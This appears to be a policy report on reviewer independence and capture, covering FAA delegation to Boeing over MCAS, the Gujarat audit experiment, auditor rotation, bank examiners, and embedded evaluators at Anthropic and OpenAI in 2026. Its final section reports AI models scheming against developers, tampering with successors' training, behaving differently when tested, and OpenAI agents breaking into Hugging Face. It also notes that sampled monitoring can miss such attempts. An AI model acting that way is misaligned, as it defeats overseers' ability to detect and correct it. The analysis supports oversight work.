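The FAA's own staff might not have caught the mistakes. Its flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become stronger, but this knowledge did not reach colleagues elsewhere in the agency. The international reviewers thought that staff shortages in the office overseeing Boeing may have left too few FAA specialists on the project, and that some of the office's engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects. The FAA also had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. Boeing also spread its description of MCAS across many documents, none of which evaluated it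 as a complete system.

In January 2019, after the first crash, the FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS. A draft concluded that Boeing's handling of MCAS, including what it told the agency, had complied with FAA regulations. The agency never finished the review because the second crash happened first. The draft is evidence that taking the approval back from Boeing would not have been enough alone, since even FAA staff looking for problems could find the system compliant. The international reviewers made the related point that a complex aircraft may meet every rule and still be unsafe because no rules cover how its systems interact.

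Although delegation did not create the defect in MCAS, it still contributed to the crashes by removing a chance to find the defect and weakening the flow of information that the arrangement depended on. Once the FAA had handed over the approval, its certification engineers had less reason to look at MCAS again, and some fully understood how it worked only after people had died. The engineers who remained responsible worked for Boeing, which wanted to avoid extra training and delay. According to World of Aviation, the Inspector General's staff also confirmed that Boeing engineers sometimes approved designs for the FAA that they had worked on themselves.

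Reviewers disagree about how much blame delegation deserves. The international team thought that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved. The House committee called the delegation excessive and accused the FAA of regulatory capture. It cited cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favor, including one about lightning protection on the 787. In a February 2020 draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report safety problems.

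FAA managers overruled their own specialists' safety position in Boeing's favor, which is stronger evidence of capture than most accusations have. Carpenter and Moss would still ask whether the specialists were right and whether Boeing's influence caused the managers' decisions. The charge is weaker for MCAS itself, because the FAA specialists who might have objected did not know enough about it to do so.

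### Evidence of pressure on unit members

Undue pressure is interference by a company with the judgement of employees who act for the FAA. The best-known evidence of it is a survey that Boeing conducted in November 2016, while it was certifying the MAX. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. Of the more than 520 members of the ODA unit who took part, 39 percent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80 percent of those had perceived it more than once. Twenty-nine percent of all participants worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their work for Boeing and their work for the FAA.

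That is about 200 people reporting pressure, too many to dismiss as a few unhappy employees. But the survey measured perceptions and did not establish that anyone changed a finding. People who experienced pressure may have been more likely to respond, while others may have held back because their employer was asking. The survey covered Boeing's delegated work in general, so it cannot show that pressure affected MCAS. The international reviewers did hear of signs of undue pressure on engineers certifying the MAX, but did not say how many cases.

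Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the House committee that 97 percent of survey respondents understood how to report undue pressure. He acknowledged that Boeing faced competitive pressure every day but said it never took priority over safety. The company's chief engineer said that managers received regular training on how to treat unit members, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's response to the survey and agreed with it. Knowing how to report pressure gives people some protection, but not much if almost three in ten fear the consequences of reporting it.

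In August 2020, the FAA proposed about $1.25 million in penalties in two cases over Boeing's 787 operations in South Carolina. It alleged that Boeing had set up its ODA unit there improperly, with members reporting to managers outside the unit, and that managers had pressured members or interfered with them. One case involved the inspection of a finished aircraft. Boeing settled both in February 2021 for $1.21 million, as HSToday reported. That is only slightly more than the discount Boeing would have owed Southwest on a single MAX if the FAA had required simulator training.

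In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's roughly 1,400 unit members, and 35 percent of them, or about 11 people, raised concerns about pressure or independence. The agency told Boeing in August that its environment did not support unit members' independence. Boeing said it took the matter seriously and was working to strengthen that independence. The FAA's interviewers did not work for Boeing, which is an advantage over the 2016 survey, but the sample was small. Even if the FAA had chosen the 32 members at random, the true share across the unit could have been from about 20 to 50 percent, so the result cannot show whether pressure had fallen since 2016.

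Pressure can also affect tests that the FAA runs itself. A Senate Commerce Committee report concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. Boeing could therefore still influence work that the FAA had taken back from unit members.

In April 2024 the union that represents Boeing's engineers alleged that Boeing had retaliated against two unit members. The union said the two had insisted in 2022 that Boeing re-examine some of its engineering work on the 777 and 787, and that managers who had resisted the extra work later gave them poor performance reviews. Boeing said its investigators had found no evidence of retaliation or interference. The union complained to the federal labour board that Boeing would not hand over the investigation report. Outsiders could not judge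 between the two accounts without that report.

### What Congress and Boeing changed

Boeing redesigned MCAS before the FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. The FAA's review had listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new software compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overpower it. The FAA also required simulator training.

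In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of the failures. A manufacturer must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots. MCAS was such a system, and a manufacturer could no longer justify leaving out the details by calling it an addition to an older one. For critical design features, the FAA must check the company's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating the findings. If this rule had existed in 2016, it would have given FAA specialists a reason to ask about the four-second assumption.

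Since January 2022, the act has also required the FAA to approve each new unit member at an airliner manufacturer. It is illegal for a supervisor at such a company to interfere with a unit member's delegated work. Unit members must report interference to an office within the company, which must investigate and inform the FAA.

Boeing opened an internal reporting system, Speak Up, in 2019 and later promoted it as a way for members of its ODA unit to report pressure. In 2021 it separated the unit's administration from Boeing's design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to give unit members neutral advice.

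Between March 2023 and February 2024, the expert panel that the act set up read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews. Its report, published on the FAA's website, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Most deal with Boeing's wider safety culture and safety management, 14 deal with delegation, and none would end Boeing's authorisation.

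The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced but not removed the opportunities for retaliation, particularly in decisions about pay and temporary layoffs. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for. Others still reported to their old supervisors despite the new structure. Employees also doubted that Speak Up was anonymous, and the panel found that a manager might investigate a complaint from within their own chain of command. The reporting system that Congress created also has this weakness, because a complaint about the company normally goes to the company first.

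The panel recommended an investigation process independent enough for employees to trust, and a clear way to resolve complaints of retaliation. It asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing unit members' ordinary managers from the annual review of their delegated work. It also told the FAA to require its managers to consult the team overseeing Boeing before settling a disputed question. FAA staff had described agreements between their managers and Boeing that overruled both the oversight team and unit members without consulting them. Approving unit members more carefully would not stop FAA managers from overruling them.

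These findings came mainly from interviews, so they show what kinds of problem existed but not how common they were. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which might have made them more guarded. The panel also asked Boeing for measurements of how well its protections for delegated work functioned. Boeing supplied none, and some panel members concluded that it was not actively checking.

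### Renewal, and the return of certificate powers

The FAA has continued to delegate work to Boeing, but under tighter control. In 2022 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years instead of the five that Boeing wanted. In May 2025 it renewed it for another three, starting on 1 June. Boeing will therefore need another renewal in 2028, which gives the FAA a set date for demanding evidence of improvement.

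The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after finding production problems. On 29 September 2025 it began to return part of this power, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The agency said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. Alternating also gives the FAA a regular sample of finished aircraft to compare with those Boeing approves, so it is a better test than returning the full power at once.

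Checks on finished aircraft would not have caught MCAS, because it was part of the approved design. Members of Boeing's unit kept their authority to make findings about designs throughout this period. The FAA's decision to let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again is therefore better evidence of the agency's confidence in the factories than of whether engineers can safely object to a design.

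The evidence on pressure since the reforms is discouraging but patchy. In October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that the FAA still had difficulty dealing with allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's manufacturing. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the member had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalties and continuing to strengthen its safety culture.

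The unit member in that case recognised the problem and made an unwelcome finding, as the system requires. But the pressure came after Congress had made interference by supervisors illegal and Boeing had reorganised its unit. A single case cannot show whether such incidents have become rarer, and a rise in complaints could mean either more pressure or more willingness to report it. The 2016 survey and the 2021 interviews used different methods and reached different groups, so comparing them cannot establish a trend. Asking the 2016 questions again, with somebody other than Boeing collecting the answers, would be a cheap way to start measuring change.

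The FAA has not finished its own repairs either. It agreed to all 14 recommendations in the DOT Inspector General's 2021 report but indicated that the work could take five years, according to NWPB's *Watchdog Faults FAA For 'Significant Misunderstanding' Of Flight System*. In June 2026, the Inspector General's office still listed two of the recommendations as open.

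## Deciding who pays, assigns and rotates reviewers

Boeing's surveys show that some unit members felt pressure, but they don't show how much of it would have disappeared if someone other than Boeing had chosen and paid them. Accidents are rare and have many causes, so case histories seldom settle such questions. A better test is to compare many similar reviews under different rules, ideally assigned at random. Researchers have done this with pollution audits and come fairly close with bank examinations.

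### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured pollution on three visits and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

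These safeguards did not work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly selected about half for a new system with four parts:

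1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

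Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants that were still under the old system, without warning their auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
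| Excess of reported over true compliance, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 points |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Auditors under the old system seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking too good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

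Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, puts the fall at 28 percent. The 0.21 figure is affected by a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped.

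Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where a plant was slightly over, so honest reports gave the owners of the dirtiest plants more reason to cut pollution.

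### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or rechecking achieved alone. The sample was too small to test them separately.

The parts probably depend on one another. Auditors who are paid more but whose work is not rechecked can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Rechecks do less good if the plant still chooses the auditor, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

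The accuracy bonus is the only part of the new system with some separate evidence for its effect. When it began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so another change that year could explain the rise. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate after a recheck at one of their ordinary plants.

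Gujarat then adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and the state has fixed their fees. But the regulator had not introduced on-site rechecks by 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Officials gave no reason, though the brief suggests a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The 80 percent figure is therefore not good evidence of how well Gujarat's present system works.

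India's national Environment Audit Rules, in force since 29 August 2025, also assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' article *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

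The experiment's lessons apply best to work that somebody else can repeat. A college can remeasure the waste water from a drain, but an engineer's judgement that a colleague's design is sound can't be checked this way. Random assignment also has greater drawbacks when reviewers need a long time to learn the product. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers for more than a year in such cases. Central payment avoids this problem because a reviewer can spend years with one company and still be paid by somebody else.

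### How long reviewers should stay

The NRC kept changing its limit on how long resident inspectors could stay at one site without measuring what the limit achieved. Researchers have better data on financial auditors, whose work leaves a long public record.

Rotation can mean replacing the individual in charge or the whole firm. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to change after five years. In 2002 three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, supported making companies change audit firms too, but Congress did not require it.

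Lennox, Wu and Zhang's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014) used records of the corrections that Chinese auditors made to clients' draft accounts. Corrections were more common in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. The successor may have brought a fresh view, and the departing partner may have been more careful because someone else would soon see the work. If so, part of the benefit comes from expecting a handover, and a company could get some of that benefit by having a second reviewer periodically redo the first one's work.

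New audit firms can also miss problems. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud in US companies' accounts was more likely during an audit firm's first three years with a client, and found no evidence that it became more likely after a long relationship. Companies that change auditors may already be in trouble, so inexperience may not explain the whole pattern. But the pattern is consistent with nuclear resident inspectors telling GAO that they need one to two years to learn a plant. Changing only the partner loses less knowledge of the client, because the rest of the team and its files remain.

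Familiarity appears to make some inspectors more lenient. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed almost 17,000 inspections of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Inspectors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Better-trained inspectors reported more violations. A factory might have improved between visits, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

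Two reviewers can also take turns. State and federal examiners alternate inspections of many US banks on a fixed schedule, so the bank cannot choose who comes next. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this schedule in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two treated the same banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. States with a wider gap between state and federal ratings later had more bank failures.

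The researchers linked the gap mainly to state examiners giving more weight to the local economy, and partly to differences in resources. They found no support for the idea that state examiners were hoping for jobs at banks. Alternation therefore revealed a difference in standards that a rule against accepting favours would not have revealed. Unlike forced relocation, it also let both sets of examiners keep their knowledge of the bank.

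### When reviewers join the industry

Studies have found that the hope of a job with the company can make reviewers either more lenient or stricter. Reviewers may become stricter if the company prefers to hire people who have proved to be skilled and demanding.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them. Similarly, *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit rating analysts who were about to join a company they rated gave it higher ratings than rival agencies did, but did not inflate their ratings of other companies.

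Kempf reached a more favourable result in *The Job Rating Game* (2020), which followed analysts who rated complex securities sold by investment banks. The banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been more accurate. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi reported in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014) that more staff left bank regulators for the private sector when enforcement was intense. This fits better with the idea that banks pay for knowledge of strict rules than with the idea that they reward leniency.

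The difference may depend on what the hiring company gains. An investment bank can use an accurate analyst's skill on many later deals, while a company being rated benefits from one generous rating. This explanation is plausible but untested. It suggests the most useful restriction is a waiting period before reviewers can join a company they have personally reviewed. A ban on all industry work would also discourage experts from becoming reviewers, and the NRC already struggled to fill resident inspector posts.

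### Bank examiners who work inside the bank

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside leading AI companies, and cited banking as a precedent. US agencies station teams of examiners at the largest banks, where the examiners can read internal records, use the banks' systems and question staff.

Examiners usually begin by giving the bank a confidential list of problems to correct. If the bank doesn't correct them, the examiners' agency can issue formal orders that require it to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers. In extreme cases, the authorities can close the bank. As with nuclear inspectors, these powers belong to the agency rather than to the on-site examiner.

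The 2008 financial crisis showed that access and legal power were not enough to make bank supervision work. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York oversees many of the country's largest banks. In 2009 its new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described examiners who deferred to the banks, and a culture in which people feared contradicting their superiors and reworked findings until everyone could agree. One employee told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting work. Beim recommended hiring people willing to disagree and making it safe for them to do so.

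The New York Fed recruited more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said that her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after about seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and *This American Life* reported on the recordings in September 2014.

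In one recording, examiners discuss a meeting at which they had questioned Goldman about a deal with a Spanish bank. One worries that pushing too hard might discourage Goldman from volunteering information in future. An evaluator whose access depends on a contract has more reason to worry about losing a company's cooperation than these examiners, who had a legal right to the information.

The recordings do not settle the dispute over Segarra's dismissal. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it dismissed her because of her performance, while Goldman said it did have a policy. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether her finding was right. Supervisors also have to correct examiners who overstate a problem, and an outsider listening to excerpts may struggle to tell whether a supervisor is correcting an examiner or suppressing a finding.

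In November 2014 the Federal Reserve Board announced a review of whether examiners' dissenting views reached decision-makers. Two years later it extended to more senior examiners a one-year ban on taking jobs at banks they had overseen. These measures addressed unheard dissent and the influence of future jobs, but examiners could still be slow to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

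### The power that AI evaluators lack

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that Amodei's comparison to bank examiners leaves out their power to compel. Under his proposal, evaluators could investigate and report but could not stop a company from training or releasing a model. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's story, Hill also thinks evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company selects them, restricts them and may ignore them. Hill adds that bank examiners work from detailed rules, but nobody has defined what frontier AI companies are forbidden to do or what should happen after a serious finding.

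Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and tests unreleased models, agreed that evaluators have no veto. But Ziegler thought they could find risks the developer had missed and force it to make an informed decision before release.

Hill is right about the difference in power, and Gujarat's plants responded most where the regulator punished most. But clinical trial monitoring boards cannot compel anyone either, and sponsors still find their safety advice hard to reject because rejecting it can lead to reports. An AI evaluator's findings could be similarly hard to reject if a company's contracts or the law attached consequences to them.

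Amodei's proposal would also let AI evaluators publish their own findings, subject to limited redactions. Bank examiners' findings, by contrast, are mostly secret, so the public often learns of them only after a bank fails. Publishing findings is weaker than ordering a company to stop, but it lets outsiders see when a company has ignored a warning.

Hill also acknowledged that bank supervision has drawbacks even with stronger powers. Examiners have failed to prevent major collapses, and critics accuse them of growing too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, which favours large companies over smaller competitors.

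### Warning signs and how they mislead

Nobody can observe capture directly. Whoever oversees a group of reviewers can count some of its likely effects, but each of these can also have an innocent explanation.

**A steady fall in findings** may mean that reviewers have stopped looking or stopped reporting what they see, or that the product has improved. In Gujarat's new system, reported pollution fell during each year, apparently because plants were cleaning up, whereas reports under the old system looked good because auditors invented them. A change in definitions can also lower the count, as the NRC's higher threshold for public findings will. The best way to tell these causes apart is to have somebody else recheck a random sample. Results that bunch just below a limit deserve a recheck even if the number of findings is steady.

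To check whether findings are being softened on review, an overseer can compare reviewers' first drafts with their final reports and record who asked for each change and why. Many changes will be legitimate, since editors correct errors and reviewers sometimes exaggerate. Changes that nearly all favour the company are therefore more worrying than many changes in both directions. Findings may also have been softened even if the drafts match, because reviewers who expect resistance may tone down the first draft themselves.

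A company may shop for reviewers by replacing a critical one with someone more agreeable, or by collecting several opinions and disclosing only the most favorable. Records of every reviewer approached, hired and dismissed would help to reveal this. Changes of reviewer are an imperfect sign, however, because companies also switch to save money or find better expertise, and a company with a compliant reviewer has no reason to switch. Price can also be a clue, because an audit that costs less than the necessary measurements, as many did in Gujarat, is probably incomplete.

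As at Boeing, a rise in reports of pressure may only mean that reviewers feel safer complaining. A fall is just as ambiguous, because reviewers who have adopted the company's outlook may no longer notice any pressure. An outside body should run any survey and ask the same group the same questions each time.

**Exits to the reviewed company.** How reviewers behaved before taking a job at the company they reviewed matters more than how many took one. An overseer can compare their findings from their last year or two with those of colleagues who reviewed the same company and stayed. With only a few reviewers, though, one unusual case can create or hide a pattern. A count of departures also misses reviewers who hoped for a job and did not get one, and people who move from the company to the reviewing organisation. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic to work on embedded assessments at METR,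 a nonprofit evaluator that Amodei named as a possible embedded reviewer. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithm audits at the University of California, Berkeley, has listed METR's hiring from AI companies among its possible conflicts of interest, and has criticised the fact that it has almost no duty to rotate. Such recruits may keep old loyalties, but they also know things about how the company works that an outsider would need months to learn.

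## Agreeing access and publication terms with an AI company

The first outside evaluators embedded in AI companies gained access through contracts rather than laws. The terms each organisation negotiated in autumn 2026 determine what these evaluators can see, whom they can question and how much they can publish.

### Why evaluators wanted to move inside

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before the model's public release. Some had it for less than a week, others for more than 20 working days.

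Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such tests miss some of the worst risks. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and that a model with the wrong goals could tamper with the training of its successor during that time. The risk also depends on the company's controls, for example on whether it monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to alarming behaviour. Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

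Apollo's main example is a July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That is a good argument for earlier access, but an evaluator inside OpenAI might also have missed the problem, just as resident inspectors worked at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for years while acid ate through the reactor lid.

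Apollo Research also accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider can learn. It thinks outsiders can still contribute, because detecting a model that is scheming (covertly working against its developers) takes skills that building a model does not. One organisation can develop those skills and use them at several companies. It can also examine secret material and publish only its conclusion, which lends a company's claims some credibility. Readers then have to trust the evaluators, much as the FAA has to trust engineers whose work it cannot fully check.

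### The promises of September 2026

In a September essay on pacing AI development, Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access", which means nearly the same access to internal systems, documents and employees as the company's own risk assessment staff have.

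Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker because a company could keep it while showing its partner far less than an employee sees.

The companies and the evaluators then described the arrangements they wanted. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was to give the company time to fix problems before publication. A week later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. Apollo warned that the new arrangements might achieve little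 if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

### Comparing the agreements

Anthropic announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September and one with METR on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four partners: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

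| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | METR: models, safety practices, risk management and incidents. Accenture: models' weaknesses, alignment and safeguards | Apollo: whether models covertly work against their developers. METR: misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce: OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire: models' internal workings |
| People and time | METR: six people. Accenture: part of a five-year investment | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
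| Payment | METR: accepts none. Accenture: Anthropic pays | METR and Transluce: accept none |
| Internal systems | METR: roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff use. Accenture: less | Selected models, records and tools, depending on the assessment |
| Employees | METR: Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo: approved employees, with notice to OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
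| What the company can keep out of the report | METR: information in narrow categories set in advance | Apollo and Transluce: confidential information. Transluce: also all results on internal-only models |
| What evaluators can say about redactions | METR: whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo and Transluce: how they affected the conclusions |

Alignment in this context means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

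Anthropic gave METR the broadest remit, while OpenAI gave each organisation a more specific task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of models during training, testing and internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. In plainer words, they are:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
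2. Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

Claims this specific let readers check whether the evaluators answered the question. But the third claim is much easier to disprove than to confirm. Suppose evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and find no attempt at subversion. The true rate could still be one in 1,000, because at that rate a sample of this size would contain no attempts about 5 percent of the time. A million uses would then include about 1,000 attempts. Evaluators might also read a record of an attempt and not recognise it.

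METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns to repeat whatever earns a high score. METR can set its own priorities within the run and sample checkpoints, the model's attempts and monitoring records. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring systems again. But the first phase covers only one run, so even a thorough review could miss a fault in another.

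Transluce also has only six weeks, far less than a resident nuclear inspector needs to learn a plant. Evaluators who already know the field will learn faster, and Transluce's question is narrow. But short pilots are better suited to checking particular claims than to learning which of a company's test results its own engineers distrust. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the pilot a first step. The two organisations intend to follow it in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader access, but have not settled the details.

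Reviewers need expertise as well as access. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse had access but lacked the necessary expertise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### Who pays and who chooses

METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce is also not taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI will pay for the computing power and provide equipment and desks.

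Anthropic is paying Accenture for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead it, including attacking models to find weaknesses. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic would have preferred funding from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source existed yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

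Central payment was only one of several changes that together made Gujarat's auditors more accurate, so that experiment cannot show how much it matters that Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Accenture is also a very large firm that could survive losing this contract, unlike many small auditors. Its other business with Anthropic may be a bigger problem. Accenture wants the tools it uses to be safe, but it also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and a damaging report could make some of those clients hesitate. Anthropic says independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, and Accenture meets that standard less well than METR does.

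OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's assessments, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests it values staying separate, but an evaluator has more to lose from a hostile report when the company it assesses might buy it. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it is more expert help for the company than a check on it.

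A company can still influence an evaluator that refuses payment, because the evaluator needs the company's permission to come back. Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose which organisations they admit. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee before the pilot, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could also use it to exclude a known critic, and an outsider would find it hard to tell why someone had been rejected.

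### What employees can tell an evaluator

Evaluators learn unwritten design knowledge mainly by talking with a company's staff. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic as encouraging staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR's team also has company laptops and office space.

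OpenAI lets Apollo talk to employees it has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

The rule may help OpenAI protect secrets, but an employee cannot discuss a worry in any depth with Apollo without the company knowing. Resident nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can speak to plant staff directly. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the risks of leaving the industry to police itself. Whatever the reasons for those firings, employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs will probably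 also hesitate to ask permission to talk.

Another clause bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

There is a fair reason for this. Employees can be wrong or speak loosely over lunch, and a company should have a chance to correct a false remark before it appears in a public report. The clause doesn't stop Apollo from using a remark to decide where to look. If an engineer says one test is unreliable, Apollo can run its own check and publish the result.

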